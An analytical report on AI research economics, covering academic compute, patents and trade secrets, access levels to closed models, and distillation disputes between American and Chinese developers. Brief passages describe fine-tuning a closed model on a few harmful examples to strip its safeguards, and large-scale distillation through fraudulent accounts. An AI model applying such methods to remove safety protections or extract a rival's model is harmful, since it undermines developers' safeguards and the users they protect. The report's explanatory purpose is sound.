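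The figure is uncertain because only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs were used, so the researchers also surveyed 229 first authors. Where they could compare an author's answer with the paper, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and 15% had used fewer. Some of the extra computing went into experiments that never reached the final version. Repeating a study may therefore take several times the computing power stated in the published paper.

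Research spending also differs greatly among universities. Allen and Taufer report that median research spending at American computing departments that grant PhDs rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025. In the latest year the growth came from the richest departments. Spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the bottom quarter stayed nearly flat. Even $45.5 million is less than OpenAI's average daily research costs in 2025, about $52 million. Grants have also become harder to win. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of computing research, made about 20% fewer new awards in fiscal 2025 with roughly the same total funding, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

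Computing power and money both draw researchers towards companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites a study that used publication records to follow researchers' careers and found that about a quarter of the AI researchers at five top-ranked institutions moved to industry. The true share may be higher, because publication records can miss people who stop publishing once a company hires them.

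Companies also compete with one another for staff, and some of the largest pay offers go to people already in industry. When Meta reorganised its AI work in 2025, it offered very large pay packages to recruit leading researchers, and Epoch AI puts the cost of hiring the head of the data company Scale AI at $15 billion. This kind of hiring moves talent between companies, not out of universities.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year alone. If both figures are right, the number had fallen by less than half before then. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but its companies and universities will have to compete for fewer newcomers.

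Most published research still comes from universities. Hao and colleagues sorted papers by the employer of the senior author and counted 4,851 from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies, although Google and Microsoft published more than any single university. Universities do less of the work of building leading models than they once did, but they still do much of the work of studying and adapting them. Nearly half of the papers dealt with how finished models run, and only 13% with pre-training, the initial and most expensive stage of building a model.

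### What public computing programmes supply

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by lending researchers computing time. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American programme for AI. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million to set up an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, for a permanent version. A broader NSF programme called ACCESS allocates time on shared machines for all kinds of research and has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current funding ends in 2027.

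These programmes are small next to a single company's cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Divided equally among the 900 NAIRR teams and educators, that would be about 520 each, or 130 times the number of GPUs that a typical academic can use. The $35 million for the new centre is not meant for chips, but if it were all spent on renting H100s, it would cover about 2,000 of them for a year, less than half a per cent of Project Rainier's capacity. This assumes a price of $1.95 an hour, Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024.

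The European Union has a similar scheme of AI factories, which give researchers, start-ups and smaller companies access to public supercomputers. The capacity of these supercomputers cannot be close to that of the hyperscalers, because public clusters worldwide had at most a fifth of the capacity on Epoch AI's list in 2025, and Europe's are only part of that.

A team that wants to test a model for hidden flaws, or to find out why a training method works, may need only a few hundred GPUs for a month. Public programmes could supply that to many teams at once, which may be a better aim than matching a company's cluster. Getting computing time to people who lack other options matters more than matching companies. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group in the United States, made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and accounted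 for roughly three-quarters of the computing time. This is probably partly because much computing research takes place there. But applying for computing time also takes staff and experience, which well-funded universities already have. A programme that awards time only to the strongest applications could narrow the gap between universities and companies while widening the gap among universities.

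### Whether company money changes what gets studied

Companies could influence academic research by funding it or by controlling the tools it needs. Gnewuch and Ruas looked for the effect of funding in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, using each paper's acknowledgements to identify its funders. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

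Papers with industry funding received a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funding. Gnewuch and Ruas put more weight on the share of papers with a high citation impact, which was 12% for industry-funded papers, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups. Those percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h5-index of 570 if 570 of its recent papers have at least 570 citations each.

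Dividing the index by the number of papers favours small groups, because the index grows much more slowly than the number of papers. The publicly funded group was about five times as large as the industry-funded one. On a rough assumption about how citations spread, if the two groups' papers had been cited equally often, the publicly funded group's index would have been a little over twice the other's, and its percentage about 5%. Most of the gap between 12% and 4% therefore probably comes from group size. The medians are better evidence, and they still show a twofold difference.

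The evidence that industry-funded research is insular, or mostly cites itself, is weaker. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average across funding types, but the same gap was even larger for publicly funded and unfunded papers citing their own groups. Industry-funded papers also directed 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for publicly funded papers and 72% for unfunded ones. The works they cited were on average 4.8 years old, compared with 5.0 for unfunded papers. These differences all point towards a narrower outlook, but they are too small to show that company funding has changed AI research much.

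A correlation between company money and citations also cannot show which caused which. Companies may choose to fund researchers who are already well known, or subjects that are already popular. They also release tools that many people cite, such as Meta's PyTorch, a software library that much AI research uses. Funding type explains little of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and interpret it as 13.3% of the variation, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8%.

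*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found little sign that working with companies changes what academics write about. Yamauchi and Katsurai examined 20,549 papers from two major conferences between 2010 and 2023 and identified 1,919 that academic and company researchers wrote together. Academics led most of these joint papers, whose content did not differ significantly from that of the other papers. This is evidence against a strong effect on topics, but the comparison would miss an effect that had already reached the whole field. If companies had made large language models the main subject for everyone, joint and purely academic papers would look alike.

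Funding from outside the industry would matter most for research on AI's harms, because companies have an obvious interest in the conclusions. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study of papers in leading journals about AI's ethical and social effects, which found that 59% had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Such a tie does not prove that the author softened a finding, but a reader who wanted to rely only on researchers without ties would have to set aside most of these papers.

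Computing power may matter more than money, but the evidence is no clearer. Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations, and a stronger one between total computing speed and citations. They conclude that greater computing power makes publication in leading venues more likely, but their comparison of papers accepted and rejected by one conference only weakly supports this. Accepted papers used more GPUs on average, but the two distributions were very similar, and the comparison included only 613 rejected papers. Well-known universities also tend to have both more GPUs and more citations, so reputation could explain the link with citations.

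A better test would compare teams that narrowly won computing time on a public programme such as NAIRR with teams that narrowly missed out, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways. This would still cover only projects that somebody proposed. A researcher with four GPUs who never considers a large experiment has no rejected paper or failed application to count. A study of papers also misses unpublished work inside companies, so it cannot show whether companies investigate a question and keep the answer to themselves or never investigate it.

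## How AI developers protect their work with patents and trade secrets

Companies have two main legal ways to stop rivals from using their research for free. A developer can patent a new training method, which means publishing it, or keep it as a trade secret, but it cannot do both with the same information because publication ends the secrecy. Frontier developers hold some important patents but rely mainly on secrecy, which weakens whenever a researcher leaves for another employer.

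### What each kind of protection offers

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for about twenty years from the application date. In return, the owner has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it. Patent offices usually publish the explanation 18 months after filing. A rival who later comes up with the same invention independently still infringes the patent by using it.

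A trade secret needs no application and has no time limit. The information must be valuable because others do not know it, and its holder must take reasonable steps to protect it, such as restricting access and having staff sign confidentiality agreements. The law covers only theft and other breaches of confidence, including the use of information by someone who knows that another person took it improperly. Anyone may discover the same thing independently, or buy a product and work out how it functions. American companies can sue over trade secrets in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and stealing them is also a federal crime.

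### Which protection fits which part of a model

A closed frontier model, which outsiders can use only as a service, has at least five parts worth protecting.

| Part | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the layout of the model's calculations) | Possible if the design improves how models work | Useful for details, but the general ideas are mostly public |
| Training data | Poor fit, since a collection of text is not an invention | Good for how the developer chose and cleaned the data |
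| Training recipe (the stages and settings of training) | Possible for single methods, but copying is hard to detect | Good |
| Weights (the learned parameters) | Poor fit, since they are numbers that training produces automatically | Very good until they leak or the developer releases them |
| Serving software | Possible for techniques that make computers run better | Good, because the software stays on the developer's machines |

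The training recipe is the clearest example of why secrecy appeals to AI developers. It consists of hundreds of small choices, few of which would merit a patent alone, and much of its value lies in knowing what failed. Even a patent on one important step would be hard to enforce, because a rival would use the step only inside its own data centre, and the patent's owner might not have enough evidence to bring a case.

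Training data is valuable for similar reasons. The small OLMo model performs well largely because of careful data selection, so developers have good reason to keep their selection methods secret. They can do this even though they don't own most of the text they train on.

Copyright also protects code as written, but not the ideas behind it. Whether it covers model weights is uncertain, because American copyright requires a human author. A rival can train its own model on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation, and developers rely mainly on their terms of use to forbid this.

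### What patent law allows

American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas. Under the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in Alice v. CLS Bank, a judge first asks whether a patent claim is directed to something ineligible, such as an abstract idea. If it is, the judge then asks whether the claim adds an inventive concept that goes beyond the idea itself.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent cases, applied this test to machine learning in April 2025, in Recentive Analytics v. Fox. Recentive had patented ways of using machine learning to schedule live events and choose which television programmes to show in each area. The court ruled that the patents were invalid because they applied generic machine learning to new kinds of data without improving the machine learning. Doing a human task faster or being first to apply the technique in a particular industry was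 not enough. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025) describes the question as new for the court.

Later decisions have taken the same approach. In July 2026 the court ruled that patents on analysing dental images were invalid, even though some claims required training on more than 1,000 images, according to The Legal 500's *AI Patent Claims* (2026). In March it had found Columbia University's malware-detection claims abstract because they did not include the improvements the university relied on. It sent that case back to the lower court for the second half of the test.

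The patent office has been more generous than the courts. In September 2025, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, its director's panel accepted a method of training a model on new tasks without worsening its performance on earlier ones, though the applicant still had to overcome an objection that the method was obvious. Ritti (2025) reported in *US Supreme Court won’t review Recentive, as USPTO formalizes Desjardins* that the office moved to formalise this looser approach in December, days before the Supreme Court declined to hear Recentive's appeal. Courts do not have to follow the office, so a company could obtain a patent that a judge later cancels. The Supreme Court declined to hear two more challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach on 16 November 2026, according to Brachmann (2026) in *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*.

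These limits affect frontier developers less than the companies that use their models. Sterne Kessler's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* concludes that inventions that improve AI itself should remain patentable, while using a generic language model to design a compound that binds to a chosen target would not be, though the compound itself might be. A laboratory that finds a better way to train large models therefore has a fair chance of a patent, while a hospital that applies an existing model to its scans has a poor one.

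European law has a similar exclusion but can lead to the opposite result. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", and the European Patent Office treats a neural network as mathematics unless it serves a technical purpose or suits a particular technical implementation. Under the office's guidelines, using a neural network to detect irregular heartbeats in a heart monitor counts as technical, but sorting documents by their text alone does not. In 2022 one of the office's boards of appeal refused a patent on a sparsely connected network because the claim did not tie the design to a specific technical task. The dental-image patents might have done better in Europe, but a general improvement to language models could be hard to patent there.

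### Who holds the patents

Patent offices worldwide granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010, according to Stanford HAI. China accounted for 74.2% of them, the United States for 12.1%, Europe for 3% and India for 0.4%. The American share has fallen from a peak of 42.8% in 2015. Stanford HAI gives the American total as 15,290 in its text and 15,920 in its chart, but only the chart's number matches the 12.1% share.

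American patents receive 52% of the citations that newer patents make to AI patents, compared with 30% for Chinese ones. Stanford HAI contrasts the 52% with the American share of grants, 12.1%, but this exaggerates the difference. The citation figure covers patents from 2010 to 2024, including years when the American share of grants was much higher, and older patents have had longer to collect citations. The share of patents that nobody has cited is a fairer measure, at 19% for the United States and 44% for China. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country.

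Stanford HAI breaks patent grants down by country, but a 2024 report by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, ranked the owners of generative AI patents. Tencent came first, the Chinese insurance group Ping An second and the search company Baidu third, all ahead of Google and Microsoft. An insurer's place near the top suggests that such rankings are a poor measure of who can build a frontier model.

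The country figures have the same problem. China had about six times as many grants as the United States in 2024, but it released fewer notable models in 2025. A patent count gives a minor application the same weight as a basic advance, and it includes inventions far from the frontier, such as Denmark's many AI patents related to wind power. It also leaves out whatever companies decided not to patent, which probably includes frontier developers' most valuable methods. A patent applies only in the territory where it is granted, so a large portfolio of Chinese patents does not stop anyone from training a model in California.

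### Google's patent on the Transformer

The most important AI patent may be Google's on the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described the architecture. Many earlier language models read text one word at a time. The Transformer instead uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each word should draw on every other word, and it can do most of this in parallel, which suits AI chips.

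Google filed its first patent application on the transformer in May 2017, a few weeks before *Attention Is All You Need* appeared. The order mattered because European law generally denies a patent for anything the inventors have already published. The American patent, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), lists the paper's eight authors as inventors and should last until about 2038. Google also has a Canadian patent, and it filed another American application in the same family in January 2024. A separate application, *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020), covers a version that only generates text, close to the design most chatbots use.

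Google does not appear to have sued anyone for infringing its Transformer patents. The patents may still have had an effect, because private licences or threats would leave no public record. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developers have all built Transformers openly, and the patents do not seem to have slowed any of them.

Google may have several reasons for not enforcing its patent on the Transformer. Other large companies have patents of their own and could sue Google in return. A defendant could also argue that the Transformer is an unpatentable abstract idea, and Google might lose the patent. Google has also benefited from improvements that outside researchers made to the architecture.

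"Attention Is All You Need" helped Google's rivals quickly. The paper introduced the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, whose T stands for Transformer, in 2018. Google gained the legal right to exclude others only when the patent office granted its patent in July 2020, about three years after the paper appeared. By then, OpenAI had already announced GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind the first ChatGPT.

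### Why secrecy has become the main protection

Those three years are one reason to prefer secrecy. A method that gives a developer a few months' lead is worth most before a patent office has published the application. A patent's twenty-year term adds little value if the method is out of date after two years. Secrecy starts immediately, and the developer can still publish later.

Companies have become much less open. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had no published training code, but in 2025 developers withheld the code for 80 of 95 models and made it open source for only 4, according to Stanford HAI. Industry researchers wrote 17 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2021 and 19 of the top 100 from 2022, but only 6 from 2024. The fall in papers is weaker evidence, because the numbers are small and the 2024 list will change as citations accumulate. Neither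 trend shows why a company withheld a particular piece of work.

Recentive's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, argued that inventors who cannot get patents will keep their inventions secret. It quoted IBM's statement that uncertainty over patent eligibility would make the company "rely more on trade secret and copyright protection". It also cited a survey in which 39% of investors said they would be less willing to invest if software patents became harder to get.

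The argument is reasonable for a company like Recentive, which sells an application of machine learning, but it explains much less about frontier developers. Improvements to the models themselves can still qualify for patents, and these companies had become secretive well before the ruling. Even if every training method were patentable, they would have reason to prefer secrecy because infringement is hard to detect and the field moves quickly. In addition, 61% of investors in the survey did not say that they would be put off.

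A patent still makes sense for an invention that rivals can see and copy, such as a chip design or product feature. Mondaq's *USPTO And Federal Circuit Decisions Reveal Patent Eligibility Parameters For AI Use* adds that a company can earn money by licensing a patented process. Licensing appeals more to a firm that wants royalties than to a developer that wants to stay ahead.

### How knowledge leaves with staff

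Confidentiality agreements bind employees after they leave, but researchers still take what they have learned with them. Much of what an experienced researcher knows is general skill, which she may use at any employer. A lot of other knowledge falls between general skill and an employer's secret source code, and its legal status is unclear. For example, a researcher who spent a year finding out that a promising method does not work can save her next employer a year by steering it towards something else. The law may protect even this negative knowledge, but the old employer would have trouble proving that she used it.

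Some employers try to protect their trade secrets with non-compete clauses, which forbid staff to join a rival for a period after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since 1872. Since 2024 its law has also covered agreements that employees signed in other states. California courts have also refused to block people from taking a job just because they would inevitably use a former employer's trade secrets. Courts in some other places, including Britain, enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable.

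The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's rule against enforcing non-competes helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook the technology companies around Boston, where employers could enforce them. Engineers in California moved easily between firms and took know-how with them. The argument is persuasive, but comparing two regions cannot separate the effect of this rule from the effects of their other differences.

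The eight researchers who introduced the Transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" are an example of this movement. All of them left Google within about six years of the paper, and several founded AI companies, including Aidan Gomez, who co-founded Cohere. If Google had never published the design, rivals would probably still have learned much of it, but more slowly and by paying to hire the people who knew it.

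### The main trade-secret cases

xAI v. OpenAI is the clearest test of whether a company can stop departing employees from taking its knowledge to a rival. In September 2025, xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching engineers to obtain confidential information, including source code for xAI's chatbot Grok. The complaint said that eight former employees had taken material with them, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had alleged no facts about what OpenAI itself had done, but she gave xAI a chance to try again.

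The revised complaint focused on Xuechen Li, an engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June the judge dismissed this version too, permanently. According to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he revealed any in the presentation. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* explains that, in her view, asking a candidate about his previous work does not amount to inducing him to disclose secrets. The case ended before a trial, so no court decided whether xAI's former staff took anything. xAI has also sued Li personally, and he denies wrongdoing.

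United States v. Linwei Ding went to trial. Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and spring 2023. The files described the chips, networking and software that Google uses to train large models. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000 in the 2025 indictment. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China. The company wrote in one document that it needed only to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

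In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day. The standard range was zero to six months, which he thought too low for the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

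An earlier dispute over self-driving cars shows that a company can succeed against a rival. Waymo, Google's sister company, accused Uber of using files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before he left. The companies settled during the 2018 trial, and Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million.

An employee who copies files risks prosecution because copying leaves a record that prosecutors can show to a jury. A rival takes much less risk by hiring a developer's researchers, provided that it does not ask for documents or knowingly use stolen ones. A developer can therefore guard its weights and code fairly well, but it has little legal power to keep its researchers' experience from reaching a rival.

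### Rewards for research and the cost of repeating it

Protection rewards expensive research, but it also makes other companies pay to rediscover the same things. Suppose a training method costs $100 million to find and is worth $120 million to each of four developers, regardless of how many of the others have it. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Total research cost ($ million) | Inventor's gain ($ million) | Gain of each other developer ($ million) | Combined gain ($ million) |
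|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four find it separately and keep it secret | 400 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| One finds it and publishes it freely | 100 | 20 | 120 | 380 |
| One patents it and licenses it for $40 million each | 100 | 140 | 80 | 380 |

Secrecy wastes $300 million in this case. Free publication avoids that waste, but every developer would rather wait for another to do the research, so perhaps nobody would do it. In theory, patent licensing solves both problems, because the inventor earns the most and nobody repeats the research.

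The example leaves out why frontier developers rarely license their methods. A method is often worth more to them when rivals lack it, and a developer that values its lead above $40 million per rival will refuse to license. To license a method, a developer would also need to know who was using it. Duplicated research can also be useful, since four teams working separately may find different solutions, and some may succeed where others fail. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the companies' research is duplicated, because they would have to compare results that the companies keep secret.

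When departing staff take a secret method to rivals, its inventor gains less from it, but the rivals avoid repeating some of the work. If the method reaches them after a year, the inventor still has a year's advantage. These leaks make it harder for the leaders to stay ahead, which weakens the third step in the argument that concentration leads to monopoly. But the knowledge goes mainly to companies that can afford to hire the people who have it. Even a university laboratory with four GPUs can read a published paper, whereas a departing researcher usually joins another well-funded developer or raises money to start one.

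## What outsiders can use and inspect in a closed model

A company that wants a rival's know-how can hire the rival's researchers. Everyone else has to learn what they can from the model itself, and the developer decides how much of it they can access. Even closed models have several levels of access, which benefit customers, rivals and safety researchers in different ways.

### Five degrees of access

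The first three rows of the table describe closed models, and the last two describe models that people can download.

| Access | Customer | Rival | Independent safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted application, such as a chatbot website | Can ask questions, but cannot see the developer's hidden instructions | Can compare quality by hand | Can spot bad answers, but can hardly run a controlled test |
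| Paid programming interface (API) | Can build the model into products | Can collect answers in bulk, though the terms forbid training a competing model on them | Can run thousands of tests of behaviour, but cannot look inside |
| Fine-tuning as a service | Can adapt the model, but cannot take the result elsewhere | Can learn a little about how the model responds to training | Can test whether more training weakens the safeguards |
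| Downloadable weights | Can run the model privately and keep it for good | Can study the design and build on it, within the licence | Can examine the internal calculations, but not what went into training |
| Weights, data and code | Can also check the data for legal problems | Can copy the whole recipe | Can trace a behaviour back to the data and, with enough compute, repeat the training |

An application adds hidden instructions and filters to the model, and the developer can change any of them at any time. If a researcher gets a dangerous answer on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday, she cannot tell whether the model, the instructions or the filter changed. An API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, reduces this problem because customers can usually pick a dated version and write most of the instructions themselves. But developers retire old versions, after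 which outsiders cannot repeat the experiment.

API tests also measure the model together with its safeguards. The results can show what an ordinary user could do today, but they provide little evidence of what a thief could do with stolen weights.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a customer's own examples. With a closed model, this happens on the developer's machines, so the customer never holds the altered weights. Even so, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, could remove most of its safeguards.

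Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot ban a user, retire the model or fix a flaw in the copies people already have. It can still set licence conditions. The French developer Mistral, for instance, included an exception based on a company's revenue in the licence for Medium 3.5, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Few releases reach the last row of the table. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists 16 notable open releases, none of them with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium came much closer when it released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

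### How a developer limits what people do with its model

The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using a model's output to build competing models. The companies also cap the number of requests an account can send and suspend accounts that break the rules.

These controls cannot easily tell a safety researcher from an attacker. To find out whether a model will help with a bioweapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which is what gets an account banned. Marciniak calls this sort of power private governance. He thinks the risk is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and users have no effective way to get them reviewed. At least the second condition applies to a suspended researcher, who cannot study Claude by switching to a competitor's model.

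Developers can also reserve some abilities for selected organisations, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refuses requests for advanced help with hacking. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and OpenAI said it would widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

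OpenAI later limited a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. During testing the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Such a list would help Firefox's engineers fix the flaws, but it would also help criminals exploit them before they are fixed, so OpenAI has a good reason to vet customers. Vetting also lets OpenAI choose which security firms get the better tool. Firms without approval have to compete with those that have it, and they cannot check OpenAI's claims about the model.

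### How distillation works

A rival that can use a model can also train on its answers. Suppose the rival wants its own model to write better code. It sends 100,000 programming problems to a stronger model, called the teacher, and throws away the solutions that fail when it runs them. It then trains its own model, called the student, to reproduce the rest.

In the original version of distillation, the student model learns from the probability the teacher model gave to every possible next word, which carries far more information than the word it chose. Customers of a closed model usually get only the text, so a student they train learns less from each question. The reasoning a model works through before it answers is better training material than the answer alone, which is one reason developers hide it or show only a summary.

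Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they treat distillation by a competitor as copying, because the competitor gets some of the benefit of their research for the price of an API bill. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would not look odd for a busy customer, so Anthropic would have had to look for patterns across accounts.

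If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, or word fragments, the total would be 16 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly 15 trillion, about a thousand times as many. Distillation on this scale therefore cannot replace the initial training of a large model, but it could help a lot with post-training, the later stage that improves performance on particular tasks. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly expects measures against distillation to slow Chinese developers' intermediate releases, and limits on computing power to hurt the training of their flagship models.

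### What the law says about distillation

The method itself is legal, and the legal risk is in how a rival gets the answers. Anthropic says the three companies broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions, which would be a breach of contract. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and a laboratory that buys Claude's answers from a reseller may not have agreed to anything with Anthropic. Even if the breach were clear, Anthropic would have to prove its losses and then collect the money from a company in China.

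Trade-secret law gives developers limited protection for their models' answers, because answers sold to the public are not secret. Developers have a better argument if a rival lied to get access, since American law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), a federal appeals court held that using software to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Developers probably have the strongest case when a rival copies hidden reasoning, because they try to keep it secret. No court appears to have ruled on the distillation of a frontier model.

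### The disputes with Chinese developers in 2026

The American companies have taken their complaints mainly to politicians. On 12 February OpenAI wrote to a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American research, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Anthropic published its accusations later that month, and in June it accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had found. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that several American agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in a joint advisory on 8 September.

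China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation was a common and neutral technique that American companies also used, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026) reported the reply in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't answer the accusation about fraudulent accounts.

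Computer Weekly raises the more awkward objection that the American developers themselves face accusations of training on other people's work without permission. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case, brought by authors. The legal claims differ, since the authors relied on copyright and Anthropic relies mostly on its terms of use, but the complaints look more alike as questions of fairness.

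It is much harder to establish how far distillation explains China's progress. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. But EconoTimes notes that the American disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. The evidence about particular campaigns comes from the companies that want protection, and outsiders cannot check their logs. VOA reports that OpenAI has linked part of an attempt to extract hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and attributes them to a new architecture.

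Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to put offenders on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to a foreign firm. By mid-October, the government had not done so over distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). In November it listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, but cited the risk that chips would be diverted (Global Times, *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*).

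CTB with Zhou Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes its models' reasoning harder to extract. The change probably also hinders safety researchers, who sometimes alter a model's earlier reasoning to see whether its answer changes.

### What developers have stopped disclosing

Outsiders also depend on what a developer chooses to publish about its model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image developer Midjourney scored 14 each. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, slightly above the 37 in the first edition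 in 2023. These seem to be the latest scores, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the index as in its third edition in October 2026.

The 17-point fall exaggerates the change because the researchers replaced or rewrote all but nine of the indicators, made many stricter, and scored a different set of companies. The average for the nine companies scored in both editions fell by only 5 or 6 points. Much of the remaining drop came from four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5.

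But the scores of those nine companies moved in different directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The other seven lost about 14 points on average, with Anthropic losing 5, Google 6 and OpenAI 14. Stricter marking probably explains part of the declines, but some companies had clearly stopped disclosing things they used to publish.

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Position in 2025 |
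|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its compute provider, Microsoft Azure | Not disclosed |
| AI21 Labs | Size of its training data, training compute and energy use | None of these |
| Meta | Number and type of chips used in training | Type of chip and total chip-hours, but not the number |
| Amazon | How it handles new versions of its models | No public protocol for its Nova models |
| Mistral | Open weights for the model scored | Closed flagship model |

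The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had to compile Anthropic's report themselves, mostly from public sources.

Anthropic explained its omissions on 27 of the 100 indicators by saying that the information is proprietary. Google argued more specifically that exact figures for training compute, combined with details of a model's design and data, could reveal its approach to competitors and help people reverse-engineer the model. This is a reasonable argument for withholding compute figures, but it hardly justifies every omission. For example, OpenAI protects very little by not naming its cloud provider, because its leaked accounts show how much it pays Microsoft.

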